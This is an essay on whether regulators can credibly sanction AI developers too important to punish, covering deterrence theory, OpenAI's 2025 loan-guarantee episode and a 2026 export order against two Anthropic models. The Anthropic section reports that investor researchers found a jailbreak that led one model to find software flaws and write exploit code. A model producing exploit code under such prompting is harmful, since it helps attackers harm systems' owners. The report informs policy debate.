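# Too Big to Fail in AI: Why Large Developers May Escape Sanctions and How Regulators Can Make Threats Credible

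## Why a severe penalty may not be believed

"Too big to fail" describes a company whose collapse would do so much damage that people expect the government to rescue it, as happened with banks in 2008. Writers have since applied the phrase to companies that build AI, and they also use it for a second worry, about punishing those companies. Laws and proposals on AI carry penalties such as fines, bans on releasing a model, and orders to destroy a model or publish it. If hospitals, banks and ministries use a company's models, a harsh penalty hurts many people who broke no rule. Officials may hold back for their sake, and a company that expects this has less reason to obey.

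A company is too important to sanction when officials hesitate to punish it severely because the punishment would hurt others. The company need not be close to insolvency. A sanction's collateral cost is the harm it does to anyone other than the violator, such as customers, workers and the state. A threat is credible when its target expects that the authority would still choose to carry it out after a violation.

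### Rescue and leniency

In *Is AI too big to fail?* (The Fulcrum, 2024), the law professor Kevin Frazier argued that OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and a few other companies had already become too big to fail. He pointed to their valuations, large firms' reliance on their products and the national security industry's interest in their plans. As a precedent, he cited a bank that lent recklessly from the mid-1970s until regulators felt they had to spend billions to keep it from failing. He writes about rescuing companies and does not discuss solvent ones that break the law.

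*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that governments cannot credibly commit to withholding a bailout from a critical sector. They often fail to charge firms for this implicit insurance, and firms that get it free have less reason to be careful, an effect known as charity hazard.

Governments face a similar credibility problem with sanctions as with bailouts. A government wants firms to believe that it will let them fail and that it will punish them if they break the rules, but officials may prefer to do neither when the time comes. A firm can pose one of these problems without the other. A very profitable company with no debts needs no rescue but may still be too important to sanction, while a laboratory close to bankruptcy may be easy to punish if its customers can move to a rival within a week. Capital reserves therefore help prevent a rescue but do little to make the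 threat of a release ban believable.

The threat of a large fine may not be credible when the company is short of money. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes the leading AI laboratories as commercially fragile because their funding far exceeds their earnings and they depend on the market's continued confidence. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in May 2026. A fine large enough to frighten investors could push a solvent company towards insolvency. Officials would then have to consider a rescue, which gives them a reason to impose a smaller fine.

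### What makes a developer important

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable models, trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, that could pose severe risks to public safety. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) instead counts any general-purpose system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. The second definition is the better guide to whose products customers would miss, although the risks in the first explain why anyone would want a severe penalty in law.

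Such a company's most important asset is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. *Unbundling AI Openness* lists weights as one component of an AI system alongside the training data, the architecture and records of performance, so copying the weights does not reproduce the whole business. Many customers never hold the weights and instead use the model through a chatbot or a programming interface, so they lose their service if the company stops operating.

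A developer might become too important to sanction because of its economic ties, its users' dependence on it, or its strategic value to a government. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), the biggest institutional investors, including pension funds and sovereign wealth funds, have trillions at stake in frontier AI and also own parts of almost every other large company. A blow to one developer could therefore hurt savers who have never used its models. OpenAI's contracts with its suppliers and investors are the usual example of these economic ties. *Who Can Say No?* also lists hospitals, banks, courts, insurers, utilities and manufacturers among the users that deploy these systems, and credit, hiring, diagnosis and maintenance among the decisions in which companies now use them. A government that relies on a company's models for defence, or fears falling behind a rival state, weakens itself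 by shutting the company down. Even if all three descriptions are accurate, whether any of these factors has stopped officials from punishing a developer is a separate factual question.

### Deterrence in two steps

The economics of punishment starts from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay he first published in 1968. Becker treated an offence as a choice like any other. Someone who gains Y from an offence, and who faces a probability p of conviction and a punishment worth f, has an expected utility of

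p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

and offends if that exceeds what he could get by spending his time otherwise. For a company that cares only about average outcomes, this comes down to comparing the gain with p times f.

Becker's p runs together two things that need separating here, the chance that the regulator detects the violation and the chance that it then goes through with the sanction. The first step of the model is therefore that a threat deters when

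gain < chance of detection × chance of imposition × size of the sanction

The second step concerns the authority, which imposes the sanction only when

benefit of imposing it > collateral cost + political cost

The company works through the second step on the authority's behalf, and puts the answer into the first.

Suppose a developer can gain $2 billion by releasing a model without a legally required safety test, and the regulator has a 50% chance of finding out. The law provides for a shutdown that would cost the company $100 billion. But a shutdown would also hurt the company's customers, so the company thinks there is only a 1% chance that officials would order one if they found the violation. Its expected loss is 0.5 × 0.01 × $100 billion, or $0.5 billion, which is less than the gain, so it releases the model. A smaller penalty of $8 billion would deter the company if it expected officials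 to impose it 80% of the time they found a violation, because the expected loss would be 0.5 × 0.8 × $8 billion, or $3.2 billion.

Even if the regulator caught every violation, the threat of a shutdown would not deter the company, because the expected loss would be $1 billion, half the gain. The chance that a sanction will be imposed depends partly on its size. The shutdown is 12.5 times as large as the $8 billion penalty, but the company thinks it is 80 times less likely to be imposed. A bigger penalty deters more only if its chance of being imposed falls by a smaller factor than the penalty grows.

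Becker recognized that because police and courts cost money, the cheapest policy in theory, if offenders are risk-neutral, is to catch very few of them and punish those few very heavily. But he also noted, crediting the economist Evsey Domar, that judges or juries may refuse to convict if punishments are very high. His example of severe penalties combined with a low chance of conviction is English criminal law of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. He adds that the death penalty was rarely imposed for less serious crimes, although the law allowed it.

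The threat of a shutdown still has some merit. It would deter the hypothetical company if the company put the chance of imposition above 4%, so the government would need to show only a little resolve. Real managers also do not simply multiply the size of a penalty by its probability. The overall chance of a shutdown in the example is one in two hundred. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reviews psychological research suggesting that people either round very small probabilities down to zero or greatly overweight them, and that such biases affect firms too. A remote threat of ruin might therefore terrify one board and leave another unmoved.

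A company's finances also matter. The same paper describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a firm takes too little care if it mainly fears bankruptcy from poor sales, and may take more than the efficient amount if it mainly fears bankruptcy from accident liability. A developer that expects to lose the commercial race unless it ships quickly mainly fears poor sales, so a possible shutdown adds little to its worries.

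In the model, the kind of penalty matters to the authority as much as the size. Becker gave each punishment a multiplier, b, that converts the offender's loss into society's loss. For a fine, b is about zero because someone else receives the money. For imprisonment, b is above one because the state must also pay for guards and buildings. Shutting down a widely used AI model plausibly has a high b too, like imprisonment.

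Officials also go easy on companies for reasons unrelated to the companies' importance. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that duties which look absolute are applied less strictly in practice. Regulators often state or imply that a firm which followed their guidance need only prevent the failure from recurring. They also find it hard to justify stringent penalties for isolated failures, since governance can only reduce risk. A light penalty for a large developer is therefore weak evidence that its size protected it, because a small developer might have received the same. Officials may also gain politically from punishing an unpopular industry. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites a survey of Americans in which opposition to local data centres rose 12 points in four months, across party lines, amid negative views of AI.

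### Time inconsistency and precommitment

A policy is time inconsistent if it is the best one to announce in advance but no longer the best one to carry out when the time comes. The modern form of the idea comes from *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) and helped earn Kydland and Prescott the economics prize (Nobel Prize, 2004). Their simplest example is a flood plain. The government would rather nobody built there, and nobody would if people were sure it would never pay for dams and levees. But people know that once the houses are built, the government's best choice will be to protect them. So they build, and the army engineers then put up levees.

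The formal version has two periods. Let x₁ and x₂ be what people do in each period, π₂ the policy in the second, and S the welfare that the policymaker wants to maximise. X₁ and X₂ are the functions that give people's choices, and X₁ depends on π₂ because people act on what they expect. When the second period arrives, x₁ has already happened, and a policymaker who takes it as given chooses π₂ so that

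∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0

The best plan, seen from the start, has a further term on the left:

∂X₁/∂π₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁]

That extra term is the effect that expecting a policy has on earlier behaviour. When the policy is a sanction, this effect is deterrence. After the violation, deterrence no longer counts in the decision because no penalty can prevent what the company has already done, and only the harm of imposing the penalty remains. The two policies are the same only if the extra term is zero.

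The problem, according to Kydland and Prescott, is that nothing makes future policymakers consider how their decisions shaped earlier expectations. It arises even when the policymaker is neither short-sighted nor confused. The flood plain example also applies quite well to AI. Every business that builds its operations on one developer's model increases the collateral harm that shutting down that developer would cause, and so unintentionally makes a shutdown less likely.

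The standard answer is precommitment, a step taken in advance that makes it difficult or damaging for the authority to back down later. In the classic treatment, *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished threats to do what one would do anyway from threats to do what one would have no incentive to do, either before or after the event. The second kind requires commitment. He thought a threat backed by commitment is "too large" to deter only if its size makes people doubt it, because a threat that works never has to be carried out.

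Schelling's *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter on nuclear deterrence, describes how hard it is to keep an adversary from expecting what his children called "one more chance". His remedy is to remove the options that one would find too attractive in an emergency, as an army does when it burns the bridge behind it. The lecture notes *Credible Commitments* sort the ways to make a commitment credible into reducing one's own freedom of action, changing one's future payoffs and manipulating risk. They also reject the common belief that a credible threat must hurt the target more than the one who carries it out.

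Governments find it hard to make a threat irreversible, because a legislature can amend a statute and a minister can grant an extension. Any loophole a developer can foresee weakens the threat from the start. Schelling pointed out that once a threat has failed to deter, both sides want to undo the commitment, though they may disagree about how. A precommitment against a frontier developer would therefore have to hold when the company, its customers and quite possibly the regulator all wanted a way out.

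Reputation can stand in for a formal commitment. In Schelling's example, a car insurer's threat to sue is more convincing than a private driver's because the insurer has a reputation to protect in later cases. A regulator of thousands of restaurants has the same incentive, but a regulator of a few frontier developers has few chances to build a reputation. The forum essay *Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'* adds that a successful threat doesn't have to be carried out, so four successes in a row give the next target no new evidence that the threatener would follow through.

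The target of a threat can also act to weaken it. Schelling mentions that it can share the risk with others before the threat arrives, or advance in steps too small to trigger a large punishment that can't be scaled down. An AI company might do the first by signing up more public agencies, and the second by committing a string of minor breaches, none of which seems worth a shutdown.

### The assurance that must come with the threat

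Even a certain penalty deters a company only if it also expects the authority to spare it when it complies. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling argued that the pain has to appear contingent on the victim's behaviour. He wrote in *The Art of Commitment* that the warning "One more step and I shoot" deters only when combined with the unspoken "And if you stop I won't". When he vaguely threatened one of his children with his anger, the threat lost all force after another child pointed out that he was already angry.

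Deterrence therefore depends on how much larger a company's expected penalty is if it violates than if it complies. In the invented example of the $8 billion penalty, a violator has a 40% chance of being penalized. If the company believes it faces a 20% chance of the same penalty even if it runs the test, because the rules are vague or the government dislikes its management, violating adds only $1.6 billion to its expected loss. That is less than the $2 billion it stands to gain, so the penalty no longer deters it, even though officials impose it quite readily. For the penalty to deter in this example, the risk to a compliant company has to stay below 15%.

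Assurance is harder to give when the authority wants a company to do something, such as repair a model already on sale, than when it wants the company to refrain from something. Schelling called forcing a target to act "compellence". It requires a deadline, and the authority must be able to lift the pressure once the company complies. A release ban that ends when the company fixes the fault meets that condition, but an irreversible penalty offers no inducement to comply once the authority has imposed it.

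### Ways to make the threat credible

One approach is to reduce the harm a penalty would do to third parties, so that officials don't need courage to impose it. Frazier's proposals in The Fulcrum were aimed at bailouts, but two of them would also help here: public services should keep analogue processes for emergencies, and governments should encourage competition so that less depends on a few laboratories. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests obligations that grow with a company's systemic importance, like those for the largest banks. Arrangements that keep a service running while its owner is punished would also limit the harm. These measures have to be in place early, since backup systems are of little use if customers start building them on the day of a ban.

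Another way to make a penalty credible is to remove discretion. Schelling warned that if the limits are not objectively defined, the target will realise that both parties will want to avoid enforcement when the time comes. He accepted that precision may require something arbitrary, such as a penalty for carrying a weapon when the real concern is its use. The AI equivalent would be to penalise a company for failing to file a test report rather than for creating an unreasonable danger, because the failure to file is easier to prove. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* (2003) notes that a rule may still prescribe different responses for different cases, provided that policymakers fix them beforehand. But lawmakers who write rules for AI will fail to foresee some cases, and if they add exceptions as a precaution, companies' lawyers may try to exploit them.

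Smaller penalties help because officials will impose them. In Schelling's example of foreign aid, cutting off a recipient entirely would hurt both sides so much that the recipient may not believe the threat. A small reduction for each small misuse of funds is believable, and the first few reductions make later ones more so. The recipient must also be able to see the reductions. In 1950 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan promised larger allotments to countries with sound policies and smaller ones to the rest, but it had not settled the base figures, so nobody could have told afterwards whether an allotment had been raised or cut. According to a footnote in *The Art of Commitment*, tanks are poor at holding off rioters who doubt that the crew will use the machine guns, and a bumper that gave a mild electric shock was a more credible threat.

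The remaining approach is to give someone else a reason to enforce the penalty. Schelling imagined handing enforcement to an agent whose salary or reputation depends on carrying out the threat, and who bears no responsibility for any further harm. An independent agency or a court partly fits this description, as do private claimants who keep the damages they win. But a commitment to a third party binds only if that party can't be drawn into renegotiation. Schelling observed that if everyone with an interest can join the talks, the bargaining range returns to what it was before the commitment. An agency is easy to bring into the talks if the government can dismiss its head at will. Dozens of separate claimants are harder to settle with, though they may also keep pursuing a penalty after it is no longer in the public interest.

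## OpenAI and the federal loan guarantee, November 2025

By the autumn of 2025 OpenAI had committed to spend about $1.4 trillion on computing power over eight years and was still losing money. On 27 October its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), wrote to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to seek federal help with the cost of building. OpenAI asked the government to widen a tax credit for semiconductor manufacturing to also cover AI servers, data centres and parts for the electricity grid (Babu, 2025). According to the news site PYMNTS, OpenAI also recommended grants and loan guarantees for manufacturers in the letter.

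### The backstop and the retraction

On 5 November Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps governments to help pay for chips. According to a transcript in *OpenAI Sarah Friar sparks firestorm* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2025), she wanted government to provide "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". She said this would make borrowing cheaper and let the company borrow more on top of its own money. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she replied "Exactly", though she also said that nothing was in the works.

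Within hours Friar took it back. She said that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments, and that she had meant only that business and government should both help to build industrial capacity, according to Common Dreams. Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn't Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote the next day that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. He said the company had discussed loan guarantees with the government, but only for building chip factories in the United States. That seems inconsistent with a paper OpenAI published in September, which, PYMNTS notes, called for federal guarantees to help AI firms buy American-made chips.

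David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, announced on 6 November that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He wrote that the country had at least five major frontier companies and that if one failed, others would take its place. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) reports that unnamed officials told Bloomberg a day later that a backstop was not under consideration.

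Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, was not satisfied, and on 18 November she wrote to Sacks and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the science office (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). She asked what help they planned to give AI companies, and whether the semiconductor tax credit and the Defense Production Act, a law for steering industry towards national defence, should be used to provide it. She also asked whether officials had met AI companies to discuss a backstop, and whether anyone had planned one, explicit or implicit. She set a deadline of 1 December, but the White House had still not answered by 29 January 2026, according to *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

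Warren sent her second letter (Warren, 2026) to Altman on 28 January. She asked for OpenAI's projected revenue in each year to 2032, the terms of its partnerships, its plan if its models stopped improving, and the dates of any talks with the government about guarantees. She also asked how much a guarantee would save the company in debt costs and whether OpenAI would share the gains with taxpayers. Warren called loan guarantees an important tool and objected only to the public carrying the risk while executives and investors kept the profit. She also noted that Altman had declined guarantees for OpenAI but had not rejected industry-wide guarantees, which would benefit OpenAI a great deal. She wanted answers by 13 February. OpenAI does not seem to have published any, though it may have replied privately.

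The episode is limited evidence of what a government would do in a crisis, because OpenAI was not failing and nobody urgently needed the help the administration refused. Sacks's announcement, like the promise not to build levees in Kydland and Prescott's example, does not bind later officials. The episode does show that openly asking for a guarantee was politically damaging. OpenAI disowned the idea in two days, and a Republican White House and a Democratic senator both opposed it.

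### What a guarantee is worth

A government that guarantees a loan promises to repay the lender if the borrower can't. Suppose a lender can earn 4% a year on safe government bonds. It will lend to a riskier company only if it expects to do as well, so the interest rate i has to satisfy

(1 − q) × (1 + i) + q × R = 1.04

where q is the chance that the company defaults within the year and R is what the lender then recovers from each dollar. If q is 10% and R is 50 cents, the interest rate comes to 10%. If the government instead promises the lender $1.04 for each dollar after a default, the lender bears no risk and can charge 4%.

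The company saves $600 million in interest for the year on a $10 billion loan, and taxpayers bear the cost. In the one case in ten in which the company fails, the government pays out $10.4 billion and recovers only $5 billion from the company's assets, so its expected loss is $540 million. The company's expected saving is also $540 million, because it pays the interest only in the nine cases in ten in which it survives. A government can charge a fee to cover its expected loss, but a fee that covers all of it also removes the subsidy.

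Friar also discussed the loan-to-value ratio, the share of an asset's price that a lender will advance. Chips lose value quickly as better ones appear. To buy $10 billion worth of chips, the company must find $4 billion itself if lenders will advance only 60% of the price, but only $1 billion if a guarantee persuades them to advance 90%.

Lenders can lower their rates without a written government guarantee. If they see an even chance that the government would pay the $1.04 after a default, their average expected recovery rises from 50 to 77 cents and the interest rate falls from 10% to 7%, which saves the company $300 million a year. Warren therefore had good reason to ask about an implicit backstop, and officials could truthfully have answered that they had no plans to provide one.

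### The case for indispensability

Frazier wrote in The Fulcrum in 2024 that the stock market already seemed to depend on a few companies' earnings. He expected that the public would have to rescue the risk-takers if a leading laboratory got into financial trouble or if one of its models turned out to be seriously flawed. A flawed model might call for a penalty and a rescue at the same time.

A few weeks after Friar's interview, *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, by the policy writer Anton Leicht, described three supports for the belief that OpenAI was too big to fail. One is the stock market. Hopes for AI had driven a long rally that President Trump took pride in, and a crash would badly hurt any incumbent. Share prices have reacted to OpenAI's troubles. When Mukunda's *Sam Altman offers a Trojan Horse to American taxpayers* appeared in the summer of 2026, the cloud company Oracle had just had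 its worst week since 2001 because investors feared that OpenAI might not meet its commitments.

OpenAI's deals also give each of its partners a reason to ask the government to keep it in business. According to Warren, OpenAI had agreed to buy $250 billion of computing services from Microsoft, which owns about 27% of it, and $300 billion from Oracle. The chipmaker Nvidia had promised to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would buy Nvidia's systems. Partners had also borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centres for OpenAI, so they carry much of the debt behind its expansion.

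The last of Leicht's supports is strategic value, the belief that the United States needs its companies to stay at the front of AI development. Leicht accepts this but is less sure that the country needs OpenAI in particular. Still, he finds it hard to see OpenAI collapsing without dragging down other AI companies, because so many deals and so much investor confidence depend on OpenAI.

Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion when Leicht wrote and at $852 billion by the summer of 2026. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* repeats reports that it was seeking $1.4 trillion in a new round. Mukunda cites leaked accounts showing an operating loss of roughly $21 billion in 2025 on revenue of about $13 billion. OpenAI's spending commitments average $175 billion a year, more than thirteen times that revenue.

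Warren estimated that the commitments exceeded OpenAI's expected revenue by up to $300 billion, but the estimate is rough. She used the company's forecast of $100 billion in sales in 2028 and assumed $200 billion in each of the following five years. She overstated the gap by leaving out the $90 billion in sales OpenAI expected in 2026 and 2027, but she also left out wages and every other cost, which would widen it.

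### Reasons to doubt it

Leicht argues that governments rescue companies for their jobs or strategic value, not their stock market value. In 2008 and 2009, the carmakers employed large numbers of people in Michigan, a state both parties wanted to win. OpenAI employs comparatively few people, mostly in California, where neither party expects a close race. But its collapse would also eliminate jobs outside the company, in data centre construction. The strategic argument worked for the aircraft maker Lockheed in 1971, but Leicht thinks it would be weaker for AI after a crash, because people would ask why such an important technology had failed to earn the revenue its makers forecast.

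He also doubts that a collapse would destroy much that is useful. A large part of the $1.4 trillion is for unbuilt data centres and unshipped chips. Other companies could use the existing data centres and chips, whereas a car factory is expensive to convert.

Daleep Singh, a former deputy national security adviser who now works for the asset manager PGIM, is more pessimistic about the chips. In Axios' *OpenAI isn't too big to fail. It's bigger*, he suggests that Microsoft and Meta are buying chips partly for fear of being left behind, and that this fear would vanish if OpenAI stumbled. Chip prices would then fall, reducing the value of the collateral behind billions of dollars of loans. He doesn't give a total for these loans, and the $100 billion that OpenAI's partners owe can't be used as an estimate because it may not all be secured on chips. Singh and Leicht could both be right, since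 the chips would still be used even if lenders who had accepted them as collateral at the old prices lost money.

Whether such losses would force a rescue depends on who the lenders are. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who helped shape the Obama administration's response to the 2008 crisis, says of AI companies that "they're not banks" (quoted in Harikrishnan, 2025, *OpenAI's Spending Surge Rekindles Fears of an AI Bubble*). Mortgage securities did so much damage in 2008 because banks, insurers and money market funds all held them and thought them safe. Technology shares make up much less of household wealth than housing did, and Furman expects something closer to the shallow recession that followed the dot-com crash. He advises OpenAI part-time on labour issues, though his answer would hardly help the company get a bailout. His comparison with the dot-com boom becomes weaker as lenders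 advance more money against chips.

Even Singh, who fears that a failure would spread through the whole sector, does not call OpenAI too big to fail, because he doesn't think the government would rescue it.

Public hostility makes a bailout less likely. Leicht thought that no shrewd politician would want to be on record supporting an unpopular industry that investors had abandoned. Commentary over the following year supported his view. On the left, Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a 'Which Side Are You On' Moment*, told Democrats that they could build a lasting majority if AI collapsed, but only if they refused to bail out the industry. On the right, The Blaze's *OpenAI wants to make its losses public property* attacked the company for trying to tie its losses to the public. Sherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, urged policymakers to prepare their refusal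 in advance. However, governments went ahead with the bank rescues even though voters disliked them.

### One company or the whole industry

Sacks ruled out a bailout for AI in general because rivals would take a failed company's place, but that reason covers only the failure of one company. If investors lost faith in all five companies at once, none of them might have the money to take on another's customers. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, makes an argument similar to Sacks's about staff. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, nearly all the employees said they would leave for Microsoft. Albergotti concludes that the failure of a technology company usefully spreads its talent to other companies, but this also depends on another company being healthy enough to hire the staff.

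The point about jobs in California also concerns OpenAI specifically. Furman's comparison with banks, the stock market's dependence on AI, and the public's dislike of AI concern the whole industry. So does most of the strategic argument, since the country needs some leading developers but not necessarily OpenAI. Leicht's point about reusable assets is more convincing if one company fails than if the whole industry does, because the most likely buyers of used AI chips are other AI companies.

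If OpenAI defaulted on its contracts, it would hurt suppliers that its rivals also use. Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist and research fellow at MIT, told Axios that in an OpenAI crisis the "whole interlocking structure just freezes solid". If he is right, Sacks's distinction between losing one company and losing the industry would not hold for long. Altman has taken the opposite view. "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail," he wrote in November 2025, adding that other companies would serve the customers and the economy would be fine.

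### From rescue to leniency

Leicht doubts that OpenAI was ever mainly seeking an actual bailout, since it might never regain the trust of investors and the public afterward. He thinks the company benefits just from seeming too big to fail. Lenders and partners feel reassured and offer better terms, and politicians who might withdraw their support have reason to fear the consequences. In his view, Friar's remark did harm by making the claim explicit. Critics began to examine it, and the White House, whose vagueness had been useful to OpenAI, had to say no.

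The political part of this applies fairly directly to sanctions, because an official who wrongly believes that OpenAI's collapse would crash the stock market will still hesitate to shut the company down.

Leniency is also easier to grant than a rescue. A bailout needs public money and officials who will publicly defend it. An agency can be lenient just by quietly closing an inquiry or repeatedly extending a deadline. Public hostility is therefore a better safeguard against bailouts than against leniency, although it may also make officials more eager to punish.

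A shutdown order may also harm customers more abruptly than a bankruptcy. A bankrupt company can often keep serving its customers while creditors look for a buyer, but a shutdown order may cut them off the same day. Reusable chips and a robust banking system do little for a hospital whose software has stopped working. The hospital needs a rival developer that can take over quickly. The argument that competitors can fill the gap is stronger when the question is whether to sanction a developer than when it is whether to rescue one, because punishing one developer does not weaken the others.

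A fine that OpenAI could easily pay would cause none of this harm. If the company argued that it was indispensable, a regulator could quote Altman's view that the economy would be fine without OpenAI.

### Federal stakes in 2026

OpenAI does not appear to have received a federal loan or guarantee since the episode, but the government has become a shareholder in many other companies. The National's *What's inside the Trump administration's $27bn portfolio?* (2026) cites a Council on Foreign Relations count of 39 deals, worth $27.7 billion, that the administration had signed by September 2026. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* later counted 43, many with loans attached. Most of the deals are with chipmakers, mining companies and quantum-computing firms. In the best-known deal, the government bought about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9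 billion in August 2025.

The government may also take a stake in OpenAI. In June 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* described more than a year of talks about shares for a fund that would pay citizens directly. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) put the stake under discussion at 5%. Trump later told *TIME* that he "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, though a source had told Reuters in July that Anthropic had held no such talks.

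Furman worries that any government stake implies a rescue if things go badly. Mukunda is more concerned about regulation, because the authority that decides which models OpenAI may release would also own part of the company. He expects politicians to face pressure to keep the share price up before every election, and notes that blame can be lopsided. The Energy Department office that lent to the carmaker Tesla also guaranteed a loan to the solar company Solyndra, and Republicans made the failed guarantee a major line of attack in the 2012 election.

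A government stake in OpenAI would weaken the threat of a release ban more than the threat of a fine. At a valuation of $852 billion, a 5% stake is worth $42.6 billion. A release ban that cut the company's value by a quarter would cost the government more than $10 billion on paper and bring in no revenue. A fine of $8 billion would reduce the value of the stake by about $0.4 billion, but the Treasury would collect the full $8 billion.

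Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a much larger stake in a bill that would take half the shares of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax and give the government votes and board seats. A government with that much control might stop a dangerous release without needing a sanction. But it would also bear half of any fall in the company's value, including half the cost of any fine.

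## The order that took two Anthropic models offline, June 2026

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. By ten that evening, Anthropic had withdrawn both models from everyone. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that investors had recently valued the company at $965 billion and that it had filed to list its shares. The order is strong evidence that officials do sometimes act against large developers.

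Anthropic had released the two models three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted organizations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

### What the Commerce Department ordered

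The order was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs an export licence for particular dealings. The Commerce Department often sends such letters about chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or giving access to any foreign national, including foreigners living in the United States and the company's foreign staff. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

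American users, whom the letter did not mention, lost access because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. The company's older models stayed on sale.

Lutnick relied on two legal powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

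Neither power seems to cover what Commerce did. Most customers use a model remotely and never receive its code or weights, and in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 Commerce had not treated remote use of cloud software as an export. A bill then before Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power. The military intelligence rule applies to named countries, but the order covered foreigners everywhere. Mayer Brown does accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual reason to fear foreign military use. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

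### The government's account and Anthropic's

The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive told the treasury secretary about the findings on 11 June. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

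Officials say they spent hours on the Friday trying to get Anthropic to act. A White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", as quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Semafor reported that David Sacks, who still advised the White House, alleged that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the jailbreak as not serious and refused to fix it (*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). Ten days before the order, the president had set up a voluntary scheme for government review of frontier models. Several sources told Fox Business that officials had warned Anthropic this release would be the scheme's first test (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

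The government also had an older reason to distrust Anthropic. It had approved 111 organizations for access to an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a *Washington Post* report that Herrera and Nolan summarize. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

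People close to Anthropic describe the Friday differently. They say the company told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection, and one told Reuters that officials had approved it. They say the government first called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, but did not explain the threat. They deny that the company ever refused to fix a fault. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to recalling a product over one narrow jailbreak, since it suspects that no developer can yet prevent all jailbreaks. It later reported that eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

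Anthropic ran that comparison itself. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, also thought the government's response was far out of proportion to Amazon's findings, though she had received the report from Anthropic. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position.

The two accounts of that Friday may be closer than they look. Anthropic didn't withdraw the models within the 90 minutes and was still arguing its case that afternoon. Officials could reasonably have taken that as a refusal, while the company thought it was asking for evidence. The two sides also disagreed about how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a recall, and the government had published no standard that would have settled the question.

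### How the suspension ended

The government withdrew the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and on 30 June he lifted the requirement for both models. The controls had lasted 18 days. Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July.

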